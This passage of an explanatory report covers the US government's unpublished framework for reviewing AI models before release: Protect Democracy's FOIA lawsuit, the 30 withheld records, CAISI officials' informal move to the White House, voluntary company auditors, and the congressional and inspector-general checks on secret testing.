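In September a coalition ranging from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen asked the White House to release the framework. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller and open-source developers and could let those companies shape the rules in their favour. Semafor reported that officials had generally left smaller companies out of their conversations. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on 10 September.

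Two Democratic senators asked about industry influence in a letter that Semafor reported on 6 October (Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). They had grounds to ask, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios, although Semafor's sources said the companies did not see the final details until 4 August. Agencies routinely consult the companies a policy affects. The usual safeguard is to publish the draft so that competitors and critics can comment too, but officials published neither the draft nor the final version.

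Security is a weaker reason to keep this document secret than to keep test results secret. An attacker would learn very little about what a model can do from rules about confidentiality and access. A list of the "trusted partners" that receive a model early is more sensitive, because thieves would learn from it which companies hold an unreleased model.

### What the lawsuit has produced

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to government records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September it sued ONCD, Kratsios's office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, and asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up the release. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, gave the group's reasons for distrust: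 the administration had retaliated against an AI company before, and outsiders could not see how it would decide which models to approve.

Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. It did not ask for classified benchmarks, thresholds or test results. If it won everything it asked for, the public would therefore learn how the government handles models, but would not get any evaluations by CAISI or anyone else.

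Kratsios's office sent the first records within two weeks, 132 pages that were nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and that she expected to agree soon on a schedule for further releases.

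On 30 October, ONCD refused to hand over the key documents despite the September agreement, which The Information reported. The fullest public account of the refusal is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a little-known news site, but it worked from the government's letter and index, which Protect Democracy had posted. The government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all.

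| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

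The refusal may not have broken the September agreement. In a court filing that month, the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record, and the agreement probably settled which records the government would search and when. An agency that agrees to process records can still claim exemptions.

The claimed national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August the White House official spoke of the framework as unclassified. Officials could have classified the document later, which the rules allow under stricter conditions once someone has requested it. Parts of it could also have been classified all along, although according to the letter no portion can be separated and released. Or the official may have been wrong.

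Internal deliberation is a reasonable ground for withholding a draft order that ONCD was discussing with government lawyers, but it is harder to apply to a finished framework that officials have already reviewed with companies. The business exemption looks strongest for the messages about trusted partners, because the government says it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists.

The index shows that officials were clearing trusted partners for early access from 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework. That supports OpenAI's mild complaint in July that the government was reviewing models before it had settled the rules. The only record the index lists on the programme's legal authority is the May draft. The government has not publicly explained its legal reasoning, though a voluntary programme may not need much authority.

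By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, so the case appeared to still be open. The judge can read the withheld pages in private before deciding whether the government has to release them.

### Moving CAISI's leaders to the White House

Reuters reported that the October plan was to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November described a looser arrangement, in which CAISI's officials "were asked to informally report" to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change, and it isn't clear whether anyone has formally changed jobs.

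Critics cited by the Associated Press feared the move would lead to altered or muted findings, while others hoped it would bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen. CAISI's main problem in June was that its tests carried little weight with decision-makers, and reporting to two of the president's advisers might fix that. But one of those advisers, Cairncross, reportedly helped order CAISI to stop publishing. An adviser who has already defended a decision to release or restrict a model also has a reason to dislike a test result that contradicts it. More money is less certain, because Congress sets CAISI's funding and no member is known to have tied an increase to the move.

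The chain of command has also become more complicated. CAISI's leaders now work in a Commerce agency and answer, at least informally, to two White House advisers. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar to coordinate the government's AI work, Reuters reported. In May ONCD had wanted to put a testing centre in the office Clayton runs.

### Whether the companies' auditors will publish anything

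On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and, by the end of the month, to hire outside auditors, Reuters reported. These steps implement the voluntary safety pact that Trump signed with AI companies in September. ABC News had noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the pact, for which Trump had asked companies to do "tremendous self-policing".

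No known term of the commitments requires the auditors to publish their findings. It is unclear whether they will report to the government or only to the companies that pay them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could add a duty to publish. As of 5 December, it is safest to assume that the public will see only what each company chooses to release.

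The auditors may check a company's internal controls rather than test its models. They would look at whether the company follows its own procedures, such as those for who can approve a release or switch off a system. A company could pass such an audit while selling a model that is very good at hacking, so these audits would complement CAISI's evaluations but not replace them. Anthropic's June proposal went further, because it would have had outside evaluators publish their reviews.

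### Who can look at secret results

Congress can still supervise secret testing through classified briefings. The law requires the executive branch to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, though officials might dispute whether testing a commercial AI model counts as one. Responsibility is also divided, because the intelligence committees oversee the NSA while the House Science Committee oversees NIST and CAISI. Members who receive a briefing can press officials privately or withhold money, but they can't ask an outside statistician to check the scores.

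Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he should be among the first in Congress to hear about classified tests. In August he and others asked in a public letter how officials judge models, which suggests that any private briefings he had did not satisfy him. A month later Protect Democracy told the court that Congress had not seen the rules, and argued that members can't oversee a programme without seeing its terms.

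Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, can read classified files and publish a summary with the secrets removed. The Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments and the NSA each have one, but the White House offices that Kratsios and Cairncross run do not. If CAISI's leaders formally moved to those offices, the Commerce Department's inspector general could find it harder to examine their decisions. Inspectors general are also less secure in their jobs since Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

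The Government Accountability Office could examine how agencies choose their tests and record their results. It accepts requests from senior members of the minority party as well as from committee chairs, so Khanna or Lofgren could ask for a review without Republican support. However, the office often has trouble getting access to intelligence agencies' work.

None of these checks is publicly known to have been used on CAISI's unpublished results or on the classified testing process. Officials could have briefed a committee without announcing it, and an inspector general can work for months before publishing anything. The only formal outside check on the testing programme that the public can follow is Protect Democracy's lawsuit, which doesn't seek the results.
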